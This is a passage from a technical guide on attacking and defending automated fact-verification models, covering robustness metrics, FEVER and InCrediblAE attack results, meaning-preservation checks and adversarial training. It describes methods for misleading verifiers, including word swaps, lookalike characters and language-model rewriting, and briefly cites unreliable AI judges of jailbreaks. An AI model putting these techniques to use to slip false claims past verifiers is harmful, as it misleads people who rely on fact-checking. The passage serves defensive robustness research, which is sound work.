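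Restricting the set to claims that every system judged correctly before the attack also helps, because it lets a defender compare transfer rates between targets. Wang and colleagues applied the same restriction in their image experiments, using 500 such samples for each evaluation unless they stated otherwise. However, a weak system in the group will misjudge many of the harder claims, which removes them from the test for every system.

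Freezing the evidence is easy for a FEVER classifier because its documents do not change. A verifier that searches the web may find different pages next week, so the defender should run the original and altered claims at about the same time and save the retrieved pages.

### The measures

The first three measures count only valid examples.

accuracy under attack = correct verdicts on valid examples / valid examples

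attack success rate = wrong verdicts on valid examples / valid examples

transfer rate = valid examples that mislead both surrogate and target / valid examples that mislead the surrogate

The transfer rate counts only claims that both the source and target models judged correctly before the attack. Many studies similarly exclude claims that the target already got wrong from the attack success rate. Accuracy under attack usually includes them, so it and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%.

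Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed two measures for cases where nobody has checked every example. Potency describes an attack a, and resilience describes a system s:

potency(a) = c(a) × average over systems of [1 − f(s, a)]

resilience(s) = Σ c(a) × f(s, a) / Σ c(a)

Here f(s, a) is the system's score on the attack's examples, between 0 and 1, and c(a) is the share of examples that are correct, which annotators estimate from a sample. A correct example is grammatical, has the right label and follows the task's rules. The sums in the second formula run over all attacks, so failing on an attack that produces mostly incorrect examples lowers a system's result only slightly.

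The BODEGA score replaces human checking with automatic measures of similarity. For each example it is

confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Each example's score is the product of confusion, semantic similarity and character similarity. Confusion is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity is how close the two texts are in meaning, as estimated by a trained model called BLEURT. Character similarity is based on the number of single-character edits that separate them. An example that changes the verdict, with a semantic similarity of 0.84 and a character similarity of 0.97, scores 1 × 0.84 × 0.97 = 0.81. An attack's score is the average over all its attempts, including failures.

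A hypothetical test shows how far these measures can diverge. A defender starts with 200 claims that both the surrogate and the target judged correctly, then alters them in two ways.

| Count | Character attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altered claims | 200 | 200 |
| Valid examples | 190 | 80 |
| Examples that change the target's verdict | 40 | 100 |
| Valid examples that change the target's verdict | 38 | 20 |
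| Valid examples that mislead the surrogate | 75 | 50 |
| Valid examples that mislead both | 30 | 15 |
| Average semantic × character similarity where the target's verdict changed | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Character attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changed verdicts, valid or not | 40/200 = 20% | 100/200 = 50% |
| Accuracy under attack | 152/190 = 80% | 60/80 = 75% |
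| Attack success rate | 38/190 = 20% | 20/80 = 25% |
| Valid successes per attempt | 38/200 = 19% | 20/200 = 10% |
| Transfer rate | 30/75 = 40% | 15/50 = 30% |
| Potency | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 |
| BODEGA score | 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

The target's resilience is (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50) / (0.95 + 0.40) = 0.71.

Rewriting changes the verdict two and a half times as often as the character attack, but it produces only 20 valid successes from 200 altered claims, while the character attack produces 38. Potency misses this because it multiplies the share of examples that change the verdict by the share that are valid. That product equals the share of valid successes only if valid and invalid examples change the verdict equally often. In the rewriting attack, 80 of the 120 invalid examples changed the verdict, compared with 20 of the 80 valid ones. Invalid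 examples are often more likely to change the verdict because some of the new verdicts are correct for the altered claims.

The defender mainly needs the attack success rate, which measures the verifier's vulnerability, and the transfer rate, which shows how much an attacker learns from a surrogate. Valid successes per attempt measure the attacker's yield. All three should appear with the counts used to calculate them.

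### The same attacks on six FEVER systems

Thorne and colleagues tried their measures on the four best systems from the first FEVER competition and two simpler baselines. One attack used 61 hand-written rules based on common sentence patterns in FEVER. A rule might turn "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into a sentence that begins "There is a movie", or negate the claim and reverse its label. Another attack paraphrased claims by swapping in synonyms and translating the claims into a foreign language and back.

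The third attack, SEARs, searches for replacement rules that change a model's verdict while keeping the meaning. Thorne and colleagues derived two sets of rules from NSMN, the competition's top system, and a third from a film-review classifier. They ran all the attacks on all six systems, with 1,000 examples per attack. They also annotated about 100 examples from each attack without knowing which attack had produced them.

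| Attack | Average loss of score | Correct examples | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| None (ordinary claims) | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| SEARs from NSMN, 9,999 claims | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| SEARs from NSMN, 1,000 claims | 53.9% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| SEARs from film reviews | 47.4% | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

Paraphrasing lowered scores the most but had the lowest potency, because only about a third of its examples were correct. Only the hand-written rules had a higher potency than leaving the claims unchanged, though they also produced some errors. One rule turned a claim that the producer of *Chinatown* is a Gemini into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

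Ordinary claims have high potency because the measure counts every error, including those that the systems make without an attack. Given this weakness, a defender should always report the potency of unaltered claims beside that of the attacks.

The SEARs results are early evidence of transfer between verifiers. The survey by Liu and colleagues classes the attack as white-box for NSMN because the rules exploit that system's predictions, but the other five systems were not used to create the rules. The rules from the larger NSMN sample lowered NSMN's score by 16.7 points more than the film-review rules did, and lowered the scores of the other three leading systems by 10.4 to 15.5 points more. Most of the extra damage therefore carried over to those three systems. The comparison is rough, because the scores include incorrect examples and the two sets of rules differ in quality.

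The Transformer system ranked fourth in the competition but first in resilience, with 58.7% against 51.1% for NSMN. Part of its lead may come from the scoring, because it answered "not enough information" to most of the rule-based examples, and FEVER requires no evidence for that verdict. A breakdown by verdict would help a defender notice when a verifier withstands attacks by defaulting to "not enough information".

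### When an attack changes the claim

The InCrediblAE competition provides a warning about automatic checks. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams attacked classifiers in five areas of misinformation detection, including fact-checking on 405 FEVER examples. Each area had three classifiers, one of them adversarially trained. These were query attacks, since the teams could query the classifiers freely and see their confidence. The results show what kinds of edit change a verdict, but they do not measure transfer.

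The organisers ranked the teams by BODEGA score. They then took 100 successful fact-checking examples from each team, all against the adversarially trained classifier. Two annotators compared each example with its original and marked whether the meaning was kept, changed or lost because the text no longer made sense. A third annotator settled disagreements. The last column below multiplies the share of changed verdicts by the share of sampled successes that kept their meaning, to estimate how often an attempt changed the verdict while keeping the meaning.

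| Team | Main changes | Changed verdicts | BODEGA score | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Word swaps and deletions | 100% | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | Word swaps | 100% | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Lookalike characters, split words | 100% | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Word swaps | 100% | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Word and character swaps | 68% | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
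| SINAI | Lookalike characters | 50% | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners also came first and second overall in the competition. Their automatic semantic scores here were 0.82 and 0.84, yet about nine in ten of their sampled successful attacks had changed the meaning of the original text. A different year or place hardly affects a similarity score, but it can change whether a claim is true. Przybyła and colleagues found such changes in OpenFact's examples.

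The human figures are also estimates. The first two annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but their disagreement is too small to explain a gap between 7% and 99%.

Synonym attacks on ordinary text classifiers have the same weakness. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimates that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. People rated individual word changes, and the estimate depends on the researchers' strict rule that an attack is valid only if every change in it is acceptable.

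#### Checking during crafting

A meaning check can guide the attack as well as filter its results. While refining a claim, the attack by Ou and colleagues kept only versions that had a sentence similarity of at least 0.85 to the original and that, according to a language-inference model, both implied the original and followed from it. For the final count, they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and required only that the new version and the original did not contradict each other. People then reviewed the examples that met only the looser standard.

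Switching off the check during crafting while keeping the final one slightly increased the share of the surrogate's verdicts that the attack changed, from 42.1% to 43.3%, but cut valid successes from 36.6% to 23.1%. About 87% of the changed verdicts were valid with the check during crafting, and 53% without it. A defender who filters only at the end can therefore lose much of the set and underestimate what a careful attacker could do.

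Without human review, the looser standard would miss some failures. For example, "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture" does not contradict "Danger UXB is a desk", but it claims less. The stricter, two-way test should catch this, because something can be a piece of furniture without being a desk.

#### AtomEval

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, built an automatic check for exactly this kind of loss. A language model trained on 2,000 hand-annotated examples splits a claim into atoms, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates, quantities or negation. A second model then tests whether the altered claim still implies each atom, and fixed rules compare details such as dates and numbers. The altered claim C′ passes only if every atom a of the original C survives:

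H(C, C′) = product over atoms of preserved(a, C′)

Each factor is 1 or 0, so an attempt fails if it loses even one atom. Added material does not matter as long as the original claim remains. The validity-aware success rate is the share of all attempts that both change the verdict and pass, which corresponds to "valid successes per attempt" in the hypothetical test.

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Mistral-7B each rewrote 400 refuted FEVER claims in five styles. The rewriters saw the evidence but got no feedback from any verifier. This makes the results a measure of unguided rewriting, like the control group described above. Cen and colleagues tested the rewrites on two FEVER verifiers, counting only claims that each had first judged correctly. Adding up their counts over the five styles gives these totals:

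| Verifier | Rewriter | Attempts | Changed verdict | Changed verdict and kept the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | GPT-4.1 | 1,655 | 454 (27.4%) | 291 (17.6%) |
| BERT | Mistral-7B | 1,655 | 871 (52.6%) | 171 (10.3%) |
| Gemma-7B | GPT-4.1 | 1,875 | 321 (17.1%) | 87 (4.6%) |
| Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | 1,875 | 998 (53.2%) | 93 (5.0%) |

Of the 2,644 apparent successes, 642 (24%) kept the original claim. When only rewrites that kept the claim count, rewriting changed 14.0% of BERT's verdicts and 4.8% of Gemma's, so BERT is almost three times as vulnerable as Gemma. Without this check, the figures are 40% and 35%, which suggests similar robustness.

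Rewrites that omit or weaken details caused the worst inflation. Mistral-7B's rewrites of this kind changed 78.4% of Gemma's verdicts, but only one of those 294 rewrites kept the claim's meaning. GPT-4.1, for example, turned the false claim that *Danger UXB* is a desk into the true statement that it is a television series, so the verifier was right to stop refuting it. A valid rewrite of the same claim mentioned the series but still said that the name refers to a type of desk.

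Ordinary quality filters missed the problem. GPT-4.1's omissions changed 41.1% of Gemma's verdicts. Requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.65 reduced that share only to 40.3%, while AtomEval reduced it to 2.1%.

Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 rewrites that had changed the verifier's verdict but failed AtomEval's check. All 40 passed after the repair, but only nine still misled the verifier, so much of the rewrites' apparent success had come from the change in meaning.

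AtomEval matched the experts' labels on 87.5% of 400 pairs. It accepted 94% of the valid rewrites, but 19% of the rewrites it accepted were invalid, so the figures for valid successes may still be somewhat too high.

The check also requires more than an unchanged verdict. The annotators in InCrediblAE applied a similar standard when they judged meaning. "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture" fails the check, yet the correct verdict is still "refuted", so a verifier that accepts it has made an error. The example can therefore be used to test the verifier, but not to estimate how often an attacker gets a particular falsehood past it. Annotators can separately record the correct verdict on the new claim and whether it still asserts the old one.

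#### Who should do the checking

The easiest way to check whether the meaning has survived is to ask a language model, but it can miss important changes. When Cen and colleagues removed the step that splits claims into atoms and had the model judge validity directly, its agreement with the experts fell from 87.5% to 69.5%, mostly because it accepted too much. *FACTWASH* (2026) reports a similar failure when a model judged whether notes saved in an AI system's memory would mislead a later reader. The model missed 14 of the 20 real notes that a person had flagged. In its explanations, it often noted that the core fact was intact but overlooked the missing qualifications.

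Attacks can also exploit a judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with 6,642 human-verified labels on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce harmful content. The judges' accuracy often fell to near chance, and their errors inflated the measured success of many attacks. A meaning check used to guide the search for adversarial claims could inflate success in the same way, because the search will favour rewrites that the check wrongly accepts. The final check should therefore use a different model or, better, people.

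Automatic judges are still useful for a first pass. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark of claims about databases, used a panel of three models and discarded any claim that at least one of them flagged, which removed about 14% of the benchmark. Discarding good examples does little harm when there are plenty. For adversarial examples, though, a strict panel may remove the valid rewrites that differ most from the original claims and leave an easier test, so people should review a sample of what it rejects.

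People should judge the remaining examples before the target model runs on them and without knowing which ones misled the surrogate. InCrediblAE checked only the successes, which shows how many were genuine but not how many valid examples the verifier withstood. The attack success rate needs both. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also has participants classify unaltered texts as a useful control, to show how often people get the label wrong without any tampering. The InCrediblAE organisers allowed about an hour for 100 pairs. At that pace, two annotators could each check 500 examples in five hours, plus time to settle disagreements.

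## Training on adversarial examples

A defender can use a fixed set of transferred attacks to find where the verifier fails. The most direct remedy is adversarial training, or training the model on adversarial examples labelled with the correct verdict. It stops most transfer attacks on image models. Results for fact verification are mixed, and the main tests used either query attacks or rule-based edits, so they provide little evidence about transfer attacks.

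### The full objective and a cheaper version

Let v be the verifier, θ its weights, and V(c) the set of all rewordings of a claim c that keep its correct verdict y*. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that

minimise the average over claims of [ max over c′ in V(c) of Loss(v(c′, E; θ), y*) ]

The inner part searches for the rewording that the current model handles worst. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model gets that rewording right. Each adjustment can change which rewording is worst, so in principle the search has to be repeated after every training step.

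This is practical for images because pixel values can change by small amounts, and a few steps along the gradient usually lead to a nearly worst-case image. Limiting the size of the change also keeps the label correct. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines the permitted changes so that every altered image keeps its true class. With claims, the attacker has to try out whole words, which takes many runs of the model, and no formula can list the rewordings that keep the verdict.

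Defenders of text classifiers therefore often use an offline version:

1. Train the verifier on the ordinary data.
2. Attack the training claims, with the trained verifier as the victim.
3. Keep the altered claims that changed its verdict, each labelled with the original claim's correct verdict.
4. Train the verifier again on the ordinary data plus these examples.

Suppose the verifier correctly refutes "Telemundo is an English-language television network", but accepts the claim when "channel" replaces "network". Adversarial training adds the altered claim to the training data with the label "refuted".

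The second round of training needs no inner search. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, who use ready-made edits in place of an attack, write its loss over the combined set T of original and altered claims as

Loss(T) = −(1/|T|) Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and ŷ is the model's estimate of the probability that the claim is true. The loss is the standard one for a binary classifier, with the altered claims as extra training data.

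The examples expose weaknesses the model had after step 1, and the second round of training may remove these while creating others. A defender can repeat steps 2 to 4, but each repetition takes as much work as the first pass.

Even one round takes a lot of computation. Przybyła and colleagues report that in the InCrediblAE competition, the word-swapping attack BERT-ATTACK needed an average of 147 queries per fact-checking example against one classifier and 164 against another. At that rate, attacking all 172,763 fact-checking examples in the training data would take 25 to 28 million runs of the model. News articles are longer and need more queries, so the organisers attacked only 6,000 of their 60,235 training articles.

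### Examples from other models

A model that trains only on attacks against itself can learn to make those attacks fail without correcting its errors, which researchers call gradient masking. The model's gradients near the training examples stop pointing towards its mistakes, so an attack that follows them fails. A transfer attacker can still find the mistakes by following a surrogate model's gradients. Djilani and colleagues recount an earlier image experiment in which training on small changes caused gradient masking. The attacker got around the defence by doubling the size of the changes, whereas training on larger changes made the model more robust.

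During adversarial training, a model can end up with distorted gradients, which weaken the examples crafted on it. Image researchers designed ensemble adversarial training to avoid this problem. The defender also attacks several other models, whose weights stay fixed, and adds the successful examples to the training data. Distortions in the trained model's gradients can't weaken these added examples, which also resemble what a transfer attacker would send. The defender can craft them once and reuse them for every later version of the verifier.

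The source models that generate training examples for a fact-verification model should be chosen in the same way as the surrogates for a test set. They should cover several tokenisers and include at least one adversarially trained model. But the defender has to keep some surrogates and some attacks out of training. If the same models supply both the training and the test examples, a good score may only mean that the verifier has learned to recognise their typical edits. None of the fact-verification experiments described below used ensemble adversarial training, so its value for this task can only be inferred from results on images.

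### Keeping the labels right

Step 3 assumes that a successful attack doesn't change the correct verdict. If the attack replaced "English" with "Spanish" in the Telemundo claim, the new claim would be true, but step 3 would still label it "refuted". Training on this example would teach the model to ignore the word that determines the verdict.

Keeping only the successful attacks makes mislabeling worse, because an edit that changes a claim's meaning is especially likely to change the model's verdict. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a word-swapping attack that turned "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" into "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Whatever label the original sentence had, it does not make sense for the edited one.

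A training set can be filtered much more strictly than a test set, because discarded valid examples can be replaced by generating more. A reasonable starting point would be the test Ou and colleagues apply while refining their attacks, which requires the old and new claims to imply each other. This test matters most for edits that soften a claim. For example, one of their attack strategies adds conditional or speculative phrasing, and "Telemundo may be an English-language network" asserts less than the original claim.

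The label must also fit the evidence. Several of Ou and colleagues' rewordings are meant to keep the search from finding the decisive page. If the verifier is trained on a reworded claim with irrelevant pages and the label is still "refuted", it learns to refute claims without evidence. The defender should either supply the correct evidence during training or use the label "not enough information" and deal with the missing page in the retriever.

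### The defended classifier in InCrediblAE

InCrediblAE tests the offline method on FEVER claims most directly. The organisers fine-tuned RoBERTa for one pass over the training data, attacked that data with BERT-ATTACK, and fine-tuned the model for one more pass on the original data and the successful attacks. BERT-ATTACK finds the words that matter most to the classifier's decision and replaces them with words that BERT suggests for the context. Przybyła and colleagues do not mention checking that the training examples kept their meaning.

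This model and a plain BERT classifier were then tested against attacks from six teams and two older attacks. The table shows the share of verdicts the attacks changed in fact checking and in propaganda detection, where the classifier decides whether a sentence uses a manipulative technique.

| Attack | Fact checking: BERT | Fact checking: defended RoBERTa | Propaganda: BERT | Propaganda: defended RoBERTa |
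|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK (words) | 77% | 79% | 70% | 32% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 53% | 46% | 36% | 17% |
| SINAI (lookalike characters) | 97% | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| MMU_NLP (words and characters) | 73% | 68% | 47% | 40% |
| Palöri (words) | 98% | 100% | 97% | 54% |
| TurQUaz (characters, split words) | 100% | 100% | 68% | 26% |
| OpenFact (words) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| TextTrojaners (words) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

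In propaganda detection, the attack used for training succeeded less than half as often against the defended model as against the undefended one. Its success rate also fell by 3 to 29 percentage points in three of the competition's other four areas. In the fourth, fact checking, its success rate rose slightly, and three attacks changed every verdict of both the defended and undefended models.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the competition had no undefended RoBERTa. The fall from 97% to 50% for lookalike characters is the largest in fact checking, but the training examples contained word swaps, not lookalike characters. RoBERTa's different vocabulary is a likelier cause. Abdelnabi and Fritz also found that lookalike characters did less damage to RoBERTa verifiers, even though theirs had no adversarial training. SINAI's average number of queries also fell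 from 251 to 43, so a shorter search may explain part of the difference.

The lack of progress against word swaps may come partly from wrong labels. Human annotators found that most of the successful word swaps they sampled from the competition had changed the claim's meaning. Nobody reported a similar check on the BERT-ATTACK examples used in training, but if many of them also changed the meaning, the second round trained RoBERTa on some wrong verdicts. Such swaps also affect the test, so the share of changed verdicts could stay near 79% even if the model improved on the valid examples.

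Training sometimes made attacks harder but did not stop them. Fazla and colleagues, who formed the TextTrojaners team, report that BeamAttack changed 87% to 100% of the defended model's decisions across the five areas, compared with 80% to 100% of BERT's. At each step, the attack keeps the most promising partly altered texts and tries several replacements in each. For fact checking, the team kept 10 texts and tried 30 replacements in each against BERT, giving 300 candidates per step. Against the defended model, it used 60 texts and 80 replacements, giving 4,800. In propaganda detection, the altered texts' average semantic similarity to the originals also fell from 0.77 to 0.55, but in fact checking it stayed about the same, at 0.83 and 0.84.

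Because these were query attacks, the test was much harsher than a transfer test. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) point out in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* that some of the competition's attacks need several thousand queries for one example, and that a real platform would block a user who sent that many. They allow 50 queries in their own main tests, based on estimates that social networks accept between 10 and 100 posts a day. A model that fails after hundreds of tailored attempts could still resist most examples made for another model. Testing this would require giving RoBERTa the valid examples that fooled BERT, both before and after RoBERTa's second round of training.

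### Language-model verifiers

The most detailed recent results concern numerical claims. Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3 models, a family of open language models, on real claims of this kind, each paired with evidence. Many of their edits to the claims change the correct verdict. For example, they changed the claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020 to say "six percent" and labeled it false, since the evidence still gives 3.5%.

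An edit that changes the correct verdict is not an adversarial example by the usual definition. It tests for the opposite fault, where the model fails to change its verdict when it should. A defence that makes a verifier insensitive to small edits would do well on ordinary adversarial examples but badly on these edits, so a defender needs to test with both.

The table gives results for the model with 8 billion parameters. The first column of figures covers the test set's 264 true claims in their original form. The second covers 1,029 altered versions that are false.

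| Training data | Original true claims | Altered claims, now false |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 86.4% | 62.8% |
| Original claims only | 95.8% | 8.7% |
| Original claims and six kinds of edit | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| Six kinds of edit only | 94.7% | 98.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much worse at detecting wrong numbers. It apparently learned to recognise true claims by something other than their figures, so it still accepted them when the figures changed. Much of the gain from adversarial fine-tuning therefore comes from reversing this damage. The improvement is 89 points over the ordinarily fine-tuned model, but 35 points over the model without any fine-tuning.

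Accuracy on unaltered true claims was 2.6 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of seven claims out of 264. When training left out one kind of edit or used only one kind, accuracy on these claims ranged from 91.7% to 96.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

Aarnes and Setty normally trained on equal numbers of original and altered claims. Somewhat unexpectedly, leaving out the originals gave slightly better results on both measures, though the difference on altered claims was only about 11 out of 1,029. They also found that including the originals reduced accuracy on edits that keep the verdict. Defenders can't conclude from this that clean data is unnecessary in general, because the altered claims here are still real claims with one number changed. Replacing clean data with the output of an attack that produces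 strange sentences would be riskier.

The choice of edits mattered much more. Aarnes and Setty trained further versions, each without one kind of edit, then tested each version on the kind it had not seen in training.

| Edit | What it does to the number | Accuracy when in training | Accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Adds "about" to a wrong value | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Range | Replaces it with a wrong range | 95.8% | 95.3% |
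| Random | Substitutes a random value of the same length | 99.5% | 94.0% |
| Negation | Inverts the value | 98.1% | 67.3% |
| Numeration | Changes the value and switches between digits and words | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| Masking | Replaces the digits with # symbols | 100% | 13.4% |

Accuracy held up for approximation, ranges and random values, which all replace the correct number with a wrong one, so training on some of them seems to protect against the others. Accuracy fell sharply for masking, which is unlike the other edits. The training may therefore provide little added protection against an attacker who invents a new kind of edit.

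The label for masked claims is also debatable. The dataset treats a claim with its number blanked out as false, though a person might reasonably say it can't be checked. A model can learn this convention from training examples but has no way to guess it without them. This affects the comparison with two older commercial models, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 74% without fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 Pro scored between 86% and 93% on four of the six edits. Its average was low mainly because it scored 17% on masking and 39% on negation.

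The fine-tuned models' advantage shrank outside the training dataset. On Spanish claims, they scored 97.5%, compared with 96.4% for the model without fine-tuning. On numerical claims from AVeriTeC, accuracy did not differ significantly, although the model without fine-tuning gave no usable verdict in 37.5% of cases.

The adaptation method also made a large difference. With the same edits, adding small trainable matrices throughout the network gave the 97.7% above, while training only 20 artificial word vectors placed before the input gave 35.8%. The first method reached 88.4% even with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, so a small budget need not rule out adversarial training.

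All of these tests supplied the correct evidence, and fixed rules produced the edits without consulting any model. The tests show that a language-model verifier can learn to read numbers carefully, but they do not measure how it performs when an attacker optimises a claim on a surrogate model, or when the rewording keeps the search from finding the correct evidence.

### Repairs for particular attacks

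Some defenders have changed the system to handle a known attack, often alongside new training data. The best-known example is DeSePtion, a 2020 project in which Hidey and colleagues produced a set of difficult claims and built a verifier to withstand them. Liu and colleagues credit it with addressing seven attacks from FEVER 2.0, the second FEVER competition, in which teams attacked one another's verifiers.

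Its repairs targeted specific kinds of attack. For claims that join several statements or require facts from several pages, the repaired system re-ranks the candidate documents and predicts the evidence and the verdict together, to collect evidence for each part of the claim. A separate step for reasoning about time handles attacks that alter dates or depend on the order of events. A fine-tuned BERT model handles ambiguous names and unusual wording. Liu and colleagues give no figure for how much the repairs improved accuracy under each attack, and they list the attack that combines several pages with reasoning about time among those that still need stronger defences.

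This approach suits attacks that expose a missing ability. If a verifier can't work out that 1994 came before 1997, training it on a few thousand more examples may help less than adding a step that compares the dates. But the approach is hard to extend. Liu and colleagues find defences for only 10 of the 38 published claim attacks, and some of these defences work by reducing a model's reliance on dataset shortcuts.

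Training can also help when evidence is missing. Liu and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Atanasova and colleagues in which an attack removes sentences or phrases from the evidence so that it no longer settles the claim. Atanasova's team trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on these examples and on comparisons between complete and incomplete evidence. The models' F1 scores for judging whether the evidence was sufficient rose by up to 16.8 points. This would help a verifier answer "not enough information" when an attacker has hidden a page, though it can't recover the page.

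### Why images look so much better

The same basic defence greatly reduces the transfer of attacks on image models. Djilani and colleagues tested nine transfer attacks on two ResNet50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. They crafted the attacks on a standard network of a related architecture and let each pixel value change by at most 4 steps out of 255. Eight of the attacks changed the standard ResNet50's decision on 44% to 90% of 5,000 images, but changed the adversarially trained network's decision on only 1.3% to 2.5%. (For one of the eight, ADMIX, the study gives 77.9% on the standard network in one place and 99.95% in another.) The ninth attack was weak against both networks.

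Much of this protection depends on the attacker choosing an undefended surrogate. The next table shows the success of one attack, GHOST, which randomly varies the connections inside the surrogate to imitate a group of models.

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet18 | 1.1% | 14.2% |
| Swin-L, a much stronger defended model | 0.5% | 8.2% |
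| A defended and an ordinary model combined | 1.7% | 6.7% |

A defended surrogate made the attack about 12 to 15 times as successful against the two individually defended models. The success rates remained far below 49%, so the defence still helped. Defended surrogates worked badly against ordinary targets, as Fenaux and colleagues also found. This conflicts with the result of Awad and colleagues.

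The last row is relevant to anyone who wants to recover clean accuracy by averaging a defended verifier with an ordinary one. The combined image model ranked second on a leaderboard of resistance to white-box attacks, yet attacks built on ordinary surrogates misled it more than three times as often as they misled Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suggest that such attacks exploit the ordinary model in the combination.

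Access to the target does not fully explain why the text results are so much worse. Djilani and colleagues also ran Square, a query attack, with up to 1,000 queries per image. It misled the adversarially trained ResNet50 on 16% of images, whereas four teams reached 100% against the defended fact-checking model.

A bigger difference is the range of permitted changes. The image attacks had to stay within a fixed limit, and the defender had trained the model on changes of the same general kind. When Djilani and colleagues raised the limit to 16 steps, the eight stronger transfer attacks succeeded on 11% to 16% of images. The InCrediblAE teams had no fixed limit, although larger edits lowered their scores. They could change a word, delete it or swap its letters, while RoBERTa had been trained on only one attack. Training on word swaps covers a small part of the changes an attacker can make to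 a sentence, as the failure on masked numbers also suggests.

Image classifiers and fact-verification models also differ in which changes they can safely ignore. An image classifier can ignore any sufficiently small change, because none of them alters what the image shows. A fact-verification model has to ignore the change from "network" to "channel" but respond to the change from "English" to "Spanish", though both replace one word. Training only on edits that keep the verdict pushes it towards ignoring both. Adding edits that change the verdict, as Aarnes and Setty do, pushes it towards comparing the altered word with the evidence.

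## Training the model not to rely on dataset shortcuts

A verifier can compare an altered word with the evidence only if it uses the evidence. Models trained on FEVER often classify claims without it, by relying on dataset shortcuts. Shortcuts that models share may help attacks transfer, so removing them (debiasing) should make transfer harder. Several methods reduce reliance on shortcuts, but almost all of their gains were measured on test sets that don't contain attacks crafted on a surrogate model.

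### Phrases that predict the verdict

Schuster and colleagues counted two-word phrases in FEVER's training claims. When "did not" appeared in a claim, the verdict was "refuted" 83% of the time, and 90% of the time in the development set. For "failed to" the figures were 88% and 96%. A rare phrase can have an extreme figure by chance, so they ranked phrases by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

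Here p(w, y) is how often phrase w occurs together with verdict y, p(y | w) is the share of w's occurrences that have this verdict, and p(y) is the verdict's overall share. A phrase scores highly only if it is common and closely tied to a verdict. "Did not" scored highest for "refuted", about twice as high as "yet to", which predicts the verdict slightly better but is rarer.

A model given only the claim might also succeed by using world knowledge. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older model, InferSent, on the claims alone. It reached 57.3% accuracy with word vectors learned from general text and 54.1% with random vectors, which contain no world knowledge. Both results are far above the 33.3% baseline, so world knowledge explains only a small part of the success.

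The shortcut is even more useful when the only labels are "supported" and "refuted". In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a RoBERTa model given only the claims reached 79.1% accuracy on supported and refuted claims. Adding the evidence raised accuracy to 92.2%.

### How the Symmetric test set works

Schuster and colleagues' mirror-image pairs, such as the one about Telemundo, form a test set called FEVER-Symmetric. They randomly chose 239 claim-evidence pairs that the top FEVER system, NSMN, had judged correctly and expanded each into a set of four, making 956 pairs. In one set, the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers appears once with evidence that he played 13 seasons there and once with invented evidence that his only team was the Giants. A model that always links "did not" to "refuted" gets one of the two wrong. Two people relabelled 285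 of the pairs and agreed with the intended verdict in 94% of cases.

| Verifier | FEVER development pairs | New Symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

NSMN is a variant of ESIM, but BERT's accuracy fell by a similar amount despite its very different architecture. This fits the idea that the models learned the same shortcut from the same data, but the published results are totals, so they don't show whether the models failed on the same pairs. The weakness also extends beyond FEVER. Liu and colleagues describe a Chinese version with pairs written by GPT-4, on which a strong Chinese model's score fell from 86.7% to 57.8%.

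### Reducing the weight of typical examples

One remedy keeps the training data as it is and makes the exceptions count for more. Schuster and colleagues give each training example i a weight of 1 + α(i), where α(i) is positive. For phrase j and verdict c, the weighted share of claims with that verdict is

b(j, c) = [Σ (1 + α(i)) over claims with phrase j and verdict c] / [Σ (1 + α(i)) over all claims with phrase j]

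They then choose the weights that

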